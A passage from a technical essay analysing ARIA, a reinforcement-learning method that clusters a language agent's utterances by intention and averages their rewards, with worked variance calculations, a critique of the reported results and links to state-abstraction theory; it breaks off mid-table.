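Most real problems are easier than this worst case. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), the number of trials needed is roughly a sum over all actions, where each action's contribution is proportional to the inverse square of its distance from the best. An action that is 50 points worse than the best therefore takes one twenty-fifth as many trials to rule out as one that is 10 points worse. A trainer may also accept any good action. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying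 Good Arms* (2019) that if $m$ of $n$ actions are good enough, the number of trials should grow with $n/m$ rather than $n$. If one message in a hundred is a good opening, the number of trials needed is about the same whether there are a thousand messages or $10^{102}$.

If good messages are extremely rare, the agent may never produce one to learn from. Theorists measure this rarity with a coverage coefficient, which is roughly how many times more probable the good responses are under the ideal policy than under the starting model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) constructs a problem with a single hidden good response. Apart from a brute-force search through the model's parameters, the only way to find it is to draw about as many responses as the coverage coefficient. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a similar limit for tasks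 that are rewarded only at the end, where the number of rewards a method has to look up grows in proportion to the coefficient. Longer responses can make the coefficient exponentially large, but they don't always, and a starting model that already wins 40 percent of its games can easily find a win.

Exponential growth also appears when a trainer reuses old games. The model has changed since it played them, so an exact correction multiplies each update by the probability of the text under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is a product with one factor per token, and *VESPO* (2026) points out that its variance grows exponentially with length. Suppose each factor is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The variance of the weight is then

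$$1.01^T - 1$$

for $T$ tokens, which is 0.22 for 20 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. ARIA trains on games collected in advance, but its training objective has no such weights. This avoids the extra variance at the price of a bias that grows as the model moves away from the version that played the games.

### Sentences that share parameters

Bandit bounds treat actions as unrelated, and Jiang and colleagues say that ordinary policy gradients also treat situations and actions as "unrelated atoms". This is true of the reward estimates, since the result of one sentence does not change the estimate for another, but not of the update, because all sentences use the same model parameters.

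A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent has $K$ equally likely sentences, half of which win 60 percent of games and half 50 percent, and the baseline is 0.55. If every sentence has its own parameter, the variance of the update stays below 0.25 however large $K$ is. But the average update gets weaker, because it is spread over more and more parameters. The noise scale works out as

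$$99(K-1) - 1$$

so the agent needs batches of 98 games with two sentences and about 98,900 games with 1,000. In this form the argument about large action spaces is correct: the noise hardly grows, but the signal fades.

Suppose the 1,000 sentences are different wordings of two offers, and a single parameter controls which offer the agent makes. Every game in which the agent makes the better offer then updates that same parameter, whatever the wording. The noise scale is again 98, and it would still be 98 with a million wordings.

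A language model lies between these two cases. It uses the same parameters for every sentence, so what it learns from one sentence can carry over to paraphrases, as it did in Ji He and colleagues' network. But a model can change its wording without changing its offer, so a lucky win may reinforce an irrelevant phrase. Averaging rewards over similar messages can reduce this noise, and it helps most when the model does not already treat those messages alike.

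## Grouping utterances by intention and averaging their rewards

Yang and colleagues calculate ARIA's group averages after the games are over and then train the model on them.

### Sorting messages into groups

A training round starts with 1,000 games. In the question games, the agent questions another model that knows the answer. In the bargaining game and a similar game about the price of a product, the agent plays against a copy of itself, so each game yields two trajectories.

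ARIA then embeds every action and every observation with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An observation is whatever the agent receives between its own messages, such as a counteroffer or the answer to a question.

The next step is average-linkage agglomerative clustering. At the start, every message forms a group of its own. The algorithm merges the two groups that lie closest together and repeats this until only one group remains. The distance between two groups $C_i$ and $C_j$ is the average distance over all pairs with one member in each:

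$$d(C_i, C_j) = \frac{1}{|C_i|\,|C_j|} \sum_{x \in C_i} \sum_{y \in C_j} \lVert x - y \rVert$$

Suppose the embeddings of four messages were the single numbers 0, 1, 5 and 7. The algorithm first merges 0 and 1, which are 1 apart, and then 5 and 7, which are 2 apart. The last merge joins the two pairs at a distance of 5.5, the average of the distances between messages in different pairs (5, 7, 4 and 6).

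The merges form a tree, and undoing the last $k-1$ merges leaves $k$ groups. Yang and colleagues choose $k$ by checking how much the averaged rewards still change when another group splits.

To see what such groups contain, they divided the messages from 1,000 bargaining trajectories into 16 groups and had GPT-4o describe what the messages in each group had in common. GPT-4o then compared neighbouring groups, moving up the tree. The top split separates offers from decisions. Offers divide into initial offers, exploratory moves and compromises, and decisions divide into those with reasons and those without.

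These names describe the stage of the game and the style of the move, not the amount of money on offer. They are also interpretations made after the grouping. The algorithm uses only distances between embeddings and does not check whether two messages in a group have the same aim.

### From groups to reward estimates

The worth of a message depends on what came before it. Accepting 40 dollars may be sensible after several costly rounds and foolish in the first. ARIA therefore averages only over messages with similar histories. It replaces each earlier action $a$ and observation $o$ with its group label $c(a)$ or $c(o)$, so the history before turn $t$ becomes

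$$\tilde h_t = \big(c(a_1),\, c(o_1),\, \dots,\, c(a_{t-1}),\, c(o_{t-1})\big)$$

Yang and colleagues print a game of Twenty Questions in which their trained agent asked first whether the hidden thing was alive, then whether it was a mammal, and then whether it was a human. The history before the third question has four labels, two for the earlier questions and two for their answers. The third question adds a fifth. ARIA would average the third question's reward with those of all other third questions that have the same five labels in the same order.

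Before averaging, ARIA discounts the final reward back to each turn. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, in a game where the agent sends $T$ messages and receives a final reward $R$, the message in turn $t$ gets

$$R(h_t, a_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t} R$$

An opening message earns more in a quick win than in a slow one, so the average for a group of openings reflects how quickly the agent won as well as how often.

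Let $\tilde a_t = c(a_t)$ be the label of the message itself, and let $\mathcal{D}(\tilde h_t, \tilde a_t)$ be all recorded cases with the same labelled history and the same action label. The new reward estimate is

$$\tilde R(h_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}(\tilde h_t, \tilde a_t)|} \sum_{(h', a') \in \mathcal{D}(\tilde h_t, \tilde a_t)} R(h', a')$$

ARIA uses this average as the advantage in the REINFORCE update, in place of $G_t - b$. The model still trains on the original wording of every message and history. ARIA uses the labels only to calculate the weights.

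The model trains offline, making three passes over the recorded games without playing new ones. The updated model then plays another 1,000 games, and the procedure starts again.

ARIA does not subtract a baseline from the average. Since the average lies between 0 and 1, no message gets a negative weight, and training amounts to imitating the recorded messages, some more strongly than others. A message with a small weight becomes less likely only because others gain more.

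### Ten opening messages

Suppose ten games begin with ten different messages. In five of them the agent opens with a concession, and the games end with rewards of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. In the other five it holds firm, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Ignoring discounting, plain REINFORCE without a baseline gives a weight of 1 to the four messages from winning games and 0 to the other six. ARIA gives every conceding message a weight of 3/5, or 0.6, and every firm message 1/5, or 0.2.

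Averaging keeps each group's total weight the same and changes only how that weight is spread over the wordings. The conceding messages total 3, whether as three weights of 1 or five of 0.6, and the firm messages total 1 either way.

To simplify, we assume that the model can set each message's probability freely and trains until its objective is as high as possible. Each message's probability then equals its share of the total weight of 4.

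| Opening messages | Probability with own results | Probability with group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding, won (3 messages) | 25% each | 15% each |
| Conceding, lost (2 messages) | 0% | 15% each |
| Firm, won (1 message) | 25% | 5% |
| Firm, lost (4 messages) | 0% | 5% each |
| All conceding messages | 75% | 75% |
| All firm messages | 25% | 25% |

Both versions learn to concede first in 75 percent of games. Without averaging, the model keeps only the four sentences that happened to win, so the one winning firm message becomes as likely as each winning concession. With averaging, it keeps all ten wordings and makes each concession three times as likely as each firm message.

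A real language model can't set these probabilities independently, because all messages share its parameters, so averaging may change less than the table suggests.

Averaging adds no evidence about which intention is better, and ten games provide very little. If conceding and holding firm were equally good, four wins scattered at random over the ten messages would produce a gap of at least 0.4 between the group averages 52 percent of the time. With 100 games for each opening, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The averages 0.6 and 0.2 look steadier than a list of zeros and ones, but their reliability depends on the size of the groups.

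### Label sequences multiply too

A message in turn $t$ has $2t-1$ labels, two for each earlier turn and one for itself. With $k$ groups, the number of possible label sequences is

$$k^{2t-1}$$

which again grows exponentially with the number of turns. The table shows what this means for ten groups and 1,000 games if all sequences are equally likely.

| Turn | Labels | Possible sequences | Messages that share their sequence with no other |
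|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | practically none |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 3 | 5 | 100,000 | 99% |

If no other message shares a message's sequence, its average is just its own discounted return. From turn 3 on, nearly every reward estimate in this example would again rest on one game. With grouping, the number of sequences still grows exponentially, but with a much smaller base than the number of action sequences that Jiang and colleagues count.

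In practice, the problem starts later because some sequences are much more common than others. The answers in Twenty Questions are "yes", "no" or a notice that the question was invalid, so they need at most three labels. If actions and observations each had three effective groups, there would be 243 effective sequences at turn 3, about one for every four games. By turn 5 there would be 19,683, and 95 percent of messages would be the only one in their group.

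Many games last that long. Guess My City is another question game, and in the example that Yang and colleagues print, the trained agent needed nine questions to find Tokyo. The ninth question has 17 labels, so even two groups allow 131,072 label sequences.

If ARIA's code applies the formula as written, averaging must mainly affect the first few turns, and later messages mostly get the same weight as under discounted REINFORCE. This inference from the formula could be tested by counting how many messages in the training data are alone in their group at each turn. Averaging over the opening turns could still be worthwhile, because many later choices come between an opening message and the result.

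A trainer can avoid the problem by matching only part of the history. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) does this for agents that use a computer's command line. It compares attempts at the same task in the same turn, grouping them by the structure of their most recent commands. It repeats this for sequences of several lengths, up to the whole episode, and combines the results. The trainer can therefore pool evidence about a later step from attempts that began differently.

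ARIA replaces a message's return with the group average, whereas this method subtracts the average of the other group members from the return. In the ten-message example, a conceding message that won would get $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and one that lost would get $0 - 0.75 = -0.75$. These values add up to zero across the group, so they do not favour conceding over holding firm. That comparison has to come from a separate part of the advantage, which depends on the result of the whole episode.

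*BiPACE* (2026) points out that grouping steps by identical observation text also leaves some groups with a single member and puts paraphrases in different groups. ARIA's embeddings help group paraphrases together, but its long label histories can still produce groups of one.

### Four games and six other methods

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two question games and two games against an opponent. The question games were Twenty Questions and Guess My City. In Guess My City, the agent has twenty questions to find a city from a list of 100. It can ask anything and gets free-form answers instead of a yes or no.

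The other pair consists of bargaining and negotiation. In negotiation, Alice sells a product to Bob, and they take turns proposing a price. Alice's payoff is the price minus what the product is worth to her, and Bob's is what it is worth to him minus the price. In one printed game, the product was worth 100 dollars to Alice and 120 to Bob, who was played by the trained agent. Alice opened at 125 and accepted 109 after two counteroffers. The agent won because Bob's payoff was 11 dollars and Alice's was 9.

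A win requires a strictly higher payoff, so neither side wins after an equal split or a game without a deal. Two equally good players could therefore each win well under half their games, and an agent that wins 50 percent of its games may be better than its opponent.

The opponents in the tests were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Yang and colleagues ran 48 configurations of the games against an opponent, 25 times each, for a total of 1,200 games. They ran 200 tests for each question game.

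They compared ARIA with the untrained model and with six other training methods. Four of the six are offline methods:

- Behaviour cloning trains the model to imitate recorded messages.
- Trajectory-wise DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of games and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Step-wise DPO does the same with individual steps.
- SPAG learns from language games that the model plays against itself.

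The other two are online methods, which generate new games throughout training. ArCHer trains a critic to score whole messages, and StarPO compares the results of whole games within groups, as GRPO does.

The table gives the percentage of games won. For bargaining and negotiation, it is the average over the three opponents.

| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation | Twenty Questions | Guess My City |
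|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.30 | 38.31 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 47.73 | 34.77 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Trajectory-wise DPO | 46.64 | 35.54 | 27.0 | 17.5 |
| Step-wise DPO | 50.13 | 42.35 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| SPAG | 30.12 | 31.11 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| ArCHer | 48.36 | 35.83 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| StarPO | 34.88 | 39.47 | 27.5 | 10.5 |
| ARIA, 1 round | 53.15 | 45.79 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| ARIA, 2 rounds | 58.85 | 47.16 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
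| ARIA, 3 rounds | 58.01 | 48.80 | 34.5 | 36.0 |

After one round, ARIA was 3.02 points ahead of step-wise DPO in bargaining and 3.44 points ahead in negotiation. After three rounds, its leads were 7.88 and 6.45 points. In the two question games, ARIA averaged 35.25 percent after three rounds, compared with 22.25 percent for trajectory-wise DPO, the best of the other methods.

The gains in the question games are uneven. In Guess My City, one round of ARIA more than doubled the success rate. In Twenty Questions, it raised the rate from 27.5 to 28 percent, which is one more success in 200 games. None of the other methods improved on the untrained model in that game.

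After three rounds, ARIA led the best other method by 7 points in Twenty Questions and by 18.5 in Guess My City. If we treat the test games as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 4.5 points. The lead in Twenty Questions could be due to chance, but the lead in Guess My City is about four times its standard error.

Results also varied by opponent. After one round of ARIA, the agent won 52.66 percent of its bargaining games against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 55.64 percent for behaviour cloning. Against DeepSeek-V3, its win rate rose from 55.26 to 67.33 percent in the second round, then fell to 55.83 percent in the third. If each figure is based on 1,200 games, these swings are too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the agent trains against a copy of itself, so what it learns may not work against DeepSeek-V3.

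### The reported averages

Yang and colleagues write that, in the two games against an opponent, ARIA beat the offline methods by 9.67 percent and the online methods by 9.83 percent. These numbers match ARIA's first-round leads, in percentage points, over the average offline method and the average online method. Including weak methods such as SPAG in an average makes the lead larger, and the lead over the strongest method is only about a third as large.

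Two printed averages for the question games don't match the results they summarize. ArCHer's results of 26 and 10 average 18, not the printed 16.25, and StarPO's 27.5 and 10.5 average 19, not 16. ARIA's reported lead of 9.82 points in these games follows from the printed averages if the untrained model counts as one of the methods. With the correct averages, the lead would be 9.14 points. The ranking of ARIA and the best other method doesn't change.

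Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.95 percent across the four games in their abstract, and repeat the figure in the version published at NeurIPS in 2025. To within rounding, it matches the average third-round lead over the best other method in each game, which is 9.96 points (from leads of 7.88, 6.45, 7 and 18.5). If they calculated it this way, almost half of the total comes from Guess My City.

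### How much data each method had

Yang and colleagues say that all methods trained on the same amount of data. This holds for the first round of ARIA and the offline methods, which each used 1,000 games per setting, but the online methods played 4,800 games, with 32 in each of 150 iterations.

ArCHer and StarPO therefore had almost five times as many games as ARIA's first round and 1.6 times as many as its three rounds combined, which makes ARIA's lead over them more impressive. But both also used a learning rate about one seventh of ARIA's, and ArCHer trained only its critic for the first ten iterations. Different settings might have narrowed the gap.

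ARIA's leads of 3.02 and 3.44 points over the offline methods after one round are better evidence for averaging than its larger leads after three. By the end of the third round, ARIA had used 3,000 games, and an improved agent had played the last 2,000 of them. Step-wise DPO could also have trained on new games from its own improved agent, but it had only one round.

### Statistical tests

Yang and colleagues ran paired t-tests to check whether those first-round leads could be due to chance. A paired t-test uses the differences between two methods under matched conditions to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an average difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

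All the p-values were below 0.05, but two in bargaining were only just below it, at 0.0475 for behaviour cloning and 0.0499 for ArCHer. The reported values are consistent with one-sided tests, which check only whether ARIA is better. Two-sided tests would double the two bargaining values to about 0.095 and 0.10. Yang and colleagues also ran 14 comparisons, which makes it more likely that some p-values fall below 0.05 by chance.

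Step-wise DPO had a higher win rate than either of these methods, yet ARIA's lead over it in bargaining had a p-value of 0.0047. This can happen in a paired test because a small, consistent difference can be stronger evidence than a large, highly variable one. The negotiation results are clearer, with a p-value of 0.0014 for ARIA's lead over step-wise DPO and values below 0.001 for all the other comparisons.

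These tests address luck in the test games. Training also involves luck, such as which games the agent happens to record. Measuring that would require training each method several times and comparing the resulting agents.

### Removing the averaging

ARIA differs from plain REINFORCE in both discounting and averaging, so a lead over other methods does not show which of the two helps. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the full method with variants that lacked parts of it. ARIA beat the variants by 17.91 points in bargaining and 13.80 in negotiation. They attribute most of the benefit to averaging and write that discounting helps assign credit to early messages but does little against noise.

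This is the most direct evidence that averaging improves the agent, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. If Yang and colleagues measured it from ARIA's first-round results, the variants won about 35 percent of games in bargaining and 32 percent in negotiation, where the untrained model won 38 percent.

The bargaining figure is also surprisingly low. Without a baseline, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 amounts to imitating the messages from won games. Behaviour cloning, also a form of imitation, reached 47.73 percent. The REINFORCE variant trailed it by more than 12 points, which may be due to something other than noisy rewards, such as unsuitable training settings. If so, averaging could look more valuable than it would against a well-tuned version of REINFORCE.

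Yang and colleagues also report that the training loss fell faster with averaging. The loss measures how well the model fits its weighted training messages, and the weights differ between variants, so a faster fall does not necessarily mean better play. The variants ended with similar losses but very different win rates.

Rewards varied less after averaging in all four games, but any grouping, even a random one, would have had this effect. A variant that averaged rewards over random groups of the same sizes would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as ARIA, the benefit would come from smoothing the weights, not from grouping by intention.

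### Other base models

ARIA worked even better on a different model of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 37.92 to 65.96 percent in bargaining and from 35.50 to 47.06 percent in negotiation. This average gain of 19.8 points shows that ARIA's success did not depend on something peculiar to Llama 3.

With the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ARIA had almost no effect. The win rate in negotiation rose from 18.22 to 20.47 percent, and in bargaining it fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the base model "consistently yields improvements", but this result hardly supports that.

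A likely explanation is the difference between sparse and noisy rewards. A model that almost never wins at bargaining may also win few games against a copy of itself, especially if the two rarely reach a deal. Most groups would then contain only zeros and average to zero. Averaging can spread the credit for a win over similar messages only if the agent wins some games.

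## What averaging does to variance and bias

In the example with ten opening messages, three of the five conceding messages and one of the five firm ones won. The rewards have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The law of total variance splits the variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid C]\big)$$

Here $A$ is the reward of a message and $C$ is its group. The first part is the average variance within the groups. The variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the conceding messages and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for the firm ones, so the average is 0.20. The second part is the variance of the group averages, 0.6 and 0.2. Each is 0.2 away from the overall average, so this part is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

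Giving every message its group's average removes the 0.20 of variance within groups and leaves the 0.04 between them. Yang and colleagues use this law to prove that averaged rewards never vary more than the original ones. The proof is correct but holds for any grouping. Randomly splitting the ten messages into two groups of five leaves less variance on average, about 0.027. A single group of ten leaves none, because every message then gets 0.4, so the agent cannot learn to prefer one to another.

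### Spread and error

ARIA's abstract reports a lower variance of the policy gradient, but the figure shows the variance of the rewards, meaning how much they differ from message to message. That variance doesn't measure how far each reward estimate is from the message's true worth, which is what a trainer needs to know.

If conceding wins 60 percent of games regardless of wording, averaging over five games instead of one reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.49 to about 0.22. This improvement depends on whether the messages in the group are equally good.

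Messages with the same intention may not be equally effective. Suppose two of five conceding messages win 90 percent of games and the other three win 40 percent. The group average is 0.6, and the variance within the group is 0.24. Averaging removes the 0.18 of that variance that comes from luck, but also the 0.06 that comes from real differences between the wordings.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the agent has tried each message. The table gives the average squared error of the reward estimates for these five messages.

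| Games per message | Each message's own average | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

With one or two games per message, the group average is more accurate than each message's own average, despite its bias. From the third game on, each message's own average is more accurate. The error of the group average doesn't fall below 0.06, however many games are added. This supports group averaging for messages that occur once, but not for a stock phrase that the agent has used in hundreds of games.

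### What the agent learns from group averages

Suppose a trainer knows the true average return $\bar q(c)$ of every group $c$ in some situation. The expected update is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \bar q(c(a))\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \sum_c \bar q(c) \sum_{a \in c} \nabla \pi(a) = \sum_c \bar q(c)\, \nabla \pi(c)$$

The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The second adds up the probabilities of all messages in a group to get $\pi(c)$, the probability that the agent expresses that intention. The result is the policy gradient of an agent whose actions are the groups, with the worth of each group held fixed. *POTEC* (Saito, Yao and Joachims, 2024) derives the same gradient for systems that first choose a group of actions, such as a film genre, and then an action within it.

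The true policy gradient has another term. Let $q(a)$ be the true expected return of message $a$, and write its probability as $\pi(c)\,\pi(a \mid c)$, the probability of the intention times the probability of this wording given the intention. Then

$$\sum_a q(a)\, \nabla \pi(a) = \sum_c \bar q(c)\, \nabla \pi(c) + \sum_c \pi(c) \sum_{a \in c} q(a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid c)$$

The last term makes the better wordings within each group more probable. Averaging removes it, so the agent learns when to concede but gets no signal about how to phrase the concession.

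The relative probabilities of wordings within a group can still change. If every message has its own parameter, the update to that parameter is proportional to the message's current probability. In a group that does better than average, common wordings therefore become more likely relative to rare ones, whether or not they work better.

A group average also reflects the wordings the agent uses now, so it can be far below the reward of the best wording available. Suppose one firm opening wins 90 percent of games and the other four win 2.5 percent each. If the agent uses all five equally often, firm openings average 20 percent. If every concession wins 60 percent, an agent trained on group averages will learn to concede, although the best single opening is a firm one. Saito and colleagues likewise note that, in their own method, the best group to choose can depend on how the system chooses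 within it.

Unlike ARIA, they correct for this by training a separate model to predict differences in reward between actions in the same group. If the model gets those differences right, their gradient estimate is unbiased, even if its predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount.

### Does the variance of the update always fall?

Yang and colleagues also state that averaging always lowers the variance of the policy gradient from a single sample. This is a stronger claim than the one about rewards, because the update multiplies each reward by a score. Their proof compares the average squares of the two updates. Let $s$ be the score and $\tilde A$ the group average. The full difference is

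$$\mathbb{E}[s^2 A^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2 \tilde A^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[s^2 (A - \tilde A)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde A\, s^2 (A - \tilde A)\big]$$

The proof keeps the first term on the right, which is never negative, and leaves out the second. Leaving it out is valid if squared scores and returns are uncorrelated within each group. The proof also does not account for the square of the average update, which is subtracted from the average square to get the variance, or for the fact that averaging can change the average update.

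A group of two messages provides a counterexample. The agent sends message 1 with probability 0.1 and message 2 with probability 0.9. It always loses after sending message 1 and always wins after sending message 2. One parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes message 1 more likely. The scores are 0.9 for message 1 and −0.1 for message 2.

1. With each message's own return, the update is $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ after message 1 and $-0.1 \times 1 = -0.1$ after message 2. The average update is −0.09, which correctly makes the losing message rarer. The variance is 0.0009.
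2. The group average is 0.9. With averaging, the update is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ after message 1 and $-0.1 \times 0.9 = -0.09$ after message 2. The average update is 0, and the variance is 0.0729.

Averaging makes the variance 81 times as large and removes the signal completely. The losing message is rare, so it has a large score, but that score added nothing to the update while it was multiplied by a return of 0. Averaging replaces the 0 with the group's mean return, which is positive, so the large score now affects the update.

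A baseline changes the variances but not the average updates. With a baseline $b$, the variance is $0.09\,(b - 0.1)^2$ for the messages' own returns and $0.09\,(b - 0.9)^2$ for the group average.

| Baseline | Variance with own returns | Variance with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in ARIA) | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| 0.9 | 0.0576 | 0 |

Averaging lowers the variance when the baseline is above 0.5. With the most common baseline, the expected return of 0.9, the variance falls to zero, but only because every update is zero. If each message keeps its own return, the best baseline is 0.1, which makes every update exactly −0.09.

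The claim does hold if all messages in a group have the same expected return. The term that the proof leaves out is then zero, and the average update stays the same. For example, if both messages win 50 percent of games, averaging halves the variance from 0.045 to 0.0225. (Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the individual results, without any grouping, has the same effect.)

### More games, same bias

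From the lower variance, Yang and colleagues derive a convergence theorem. With $N$ independent games and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the update from one game, the distance between the estimated gradient $\hat g$ and its target $g$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

If averaging halves $\sigma^2$, half as many games give the same precision. But the proof defines $g$ as the average of the updates that use group averages, and that average isn't necessarily the true policy gradient. In the counterexample, $g$ is 0 and the true gradient is −0.09, so a million games would bring the estimate very close to 0 instead of −0.09.

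The theorem also treats the games as independent, although ARIA calculates the group averages from the same games that it trains on. A lucky win raises the weight of every message in its group. To see what this does, take one group of $n$ messages with scores $s_i$, rewards $A_i$ and averages $\bar s$ and $\bar A$. Without averaging, the group contributes

$$\sum_i s_i A_i = n\,\bar s\,\bar A + \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(A_i - \bar A)$$

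With averaging, the group contributes only $n\,\bar s\,\bar A$. This removes the sum containing all the differences in results between individual wordings, whether real or due to luck. The luck in $\bar A$ remains, so the comparison between intentions is exactly as noisy as before.

In the earlier case of two offers with many wordings each, one parameter controlled which offer the agent made, and a batch needed 98 games for the noise to be no larger than the signal. If the trainer knew the true group averages, the variance would drop to zero, and one game would be enough. If the trainer instead estimates the averages from the batch itself, the batch still needs 98 games, because all wordings of an offer have the same score and the update is therefore identical to the one without averaging.

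Averaging therefore helps only to the extent that a model can change its wording without changing its intention, as a large language model can.

### When the bias is small

To limit the bias, Yang and colleagues assume that the messages in a group are nearly interchangeable. They call two messages $\varepsilon$-bisimilar if two things hold in every situation:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
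- The probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

For example, if the other player accepts an offer 40 percent of the time with one wording and 43 percent with another, and otherwise rejects it in the same way, the total variation is 0.03.

If all messages in every group meet this condition, the theorem limits the bias of the update to a constant times $\varepsilon$, because messages with similar rewards and consequences have similar expected returns. The proof shows that expected returns within a group differ by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In games with a single final reward between 0 and 1, they differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The bias is then at most the average length of the score times the largest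 difference within a group.

A small bias can matter if the signal is also small. If conceding wins 60 percent of games and holding firm wins 50, the signal comes from a gap of ten points. If wordings within a group also differ by ten points, they can produce a bias of about the same size. A trainer should compare the differences within groups to the differences between groups.

The condition is also hard to check for free-text messages, and nearly impossible to meet if read literally. A language-model opponent reads the whole conversation, so the state after a message includes its exact wording. Two different wordings therefore never lead to the same state, and the total variation is 1, its maximum, even if both wordings have the same effect on the opponent.

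Comparing only the chance of winning would be easier, but detecting even a gap of ten percentage points takes hundreds of games with each message. A trainer who could play that many would not need to group the messages. ARIA uses embeddings instead, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these may miss fine differences in behaviour. A short distance between two embeddings does not guarantee any particular $\varepsilon$.

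The theorem compares messages sent after the same history, but ARIA also merges histories. If counteroffers of 30 and 42 dollars fall into one group, ARIA may average the results of accepting either, even though the two acceptances could have very different values despite identical wording.

### Older theory of grouping

Reinforcement learning researchers studied such groupings, which they call abstractions, long before language agents existed. Most of their results concern Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The abstractions usually group states rather than actions.

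Exact bisimulation treats two states as equivalent only if they have the same reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. It compares groups of next states rather than individual ones, so two wordings that lead to equivalent conversations can count as the same. But Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call it too strict, because a tiny change in one probability can separate two states that are practically the same. They replace the yes-or-no test with distances between states and prove that states a short distance apart have similar values under the best policy.

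They tested two such distances on a grid of 25 cells. One is based on total variation, as in ARIA's condition. With a high discount factor, the grouping jumped from no grouping to a single group as they relaxed the threshold. The other is the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which Jiang and colleagues use in HPO. It also takes into account how similar the next states are. If one wording usually gets the reply "Deal" and another "OK, deal", total variation treats these as entirely different results, but the Kantorovich distance can be small. In the test, the grouping changed more gradually with the Kantorovich distance, but the distance took 100 to 10,000 times as long to compute.

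Full bisimulation is often more than a trainer needs. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five kinds of grouping, which the same researchers summarize in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From the strictest to the loosest, the states in a group share:

1. the rewards and transitions of every action (bisimulation)
2. the value of every action under every policy
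3. the value of every action under the best policy
4. the best action and its value
5. the best action only

The best policy for the grouped problem is also the best for the original under any of the first four kinds of grouping, but it may not be under the fifth. In one small grid world, the fifth kind kept only the agent's horizontal position, and planning with it led to a worse policy.

ARIA's update needs a weaker condition than bisimulation to be unbiased. For messages sent after the same history, it is enough that all messages in a group have the same expected return $q(a)$ under the current policy, because the deleted term is then zero. The opponent's replies to those messages may differ completely.

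For merged histories, the closest result comes from Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*. They study agents for which every history is unique, as it nearly always is in a conversation, and they group pairs of a history and an action. If the pairs in each group have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other under the best policy, acting on the grouped problem loses at most

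$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Histories in the same group need not continue in the same way. But grouping histories by value alone does not give the same guarantee, because two conversations may both have a value of 0.5 even though the agent should accept in one and refuse in the other.

These guarantees apply to an agent that plans with the groups, but ARIA's model still reads the full text and uses the groups only for its rewards. The guarantees also require values that the trainer doesn't know in advance, since the purpose of training is to learn them.

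The bounds can also be very loose. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove that grouping states whose action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. They tested such groupings with a discount factor of 0.95, for which the highest possible value is 20. In a task where a taxi takes passengers to their destinations, grouping states lost no value up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.025, at which the bound allows a loss of 20.

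Beyond that point, the taxi's performance fell sharply. Abel and his co-authors explain that once a grouping removes information the agent needs to reach its goal, the agent can't earn any reward. In a task with random transitions and many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly. A question game with one correct answer is more like the taxi task, because merging two answers that point to different cities could stop the agent from finding the right city.

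## How many groups to use and which utterances to keep apart

Using more groups makes the messages in each group more alike, so each average mixes fewer messages of different value, but it is also computed from fewer games.

Suppose 1,000 games begin with 1,000 different messages, whose true chances of winning are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent. Suppose also that a trainer could sort them perfectly into $k$ equal groups, from the worst messages to the best. The average squared error of the reward estimates is then

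$$\frac{0.4^2}{12\,k^2} + \frac{0.237\,k}{1000}$$

The first term comes from real differences between messages in the same group, and the second comes from chance. (The average variance of a single result is 0.237.) The table gives the square root of this error, in percentage points.

| Groups | Messages per group | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
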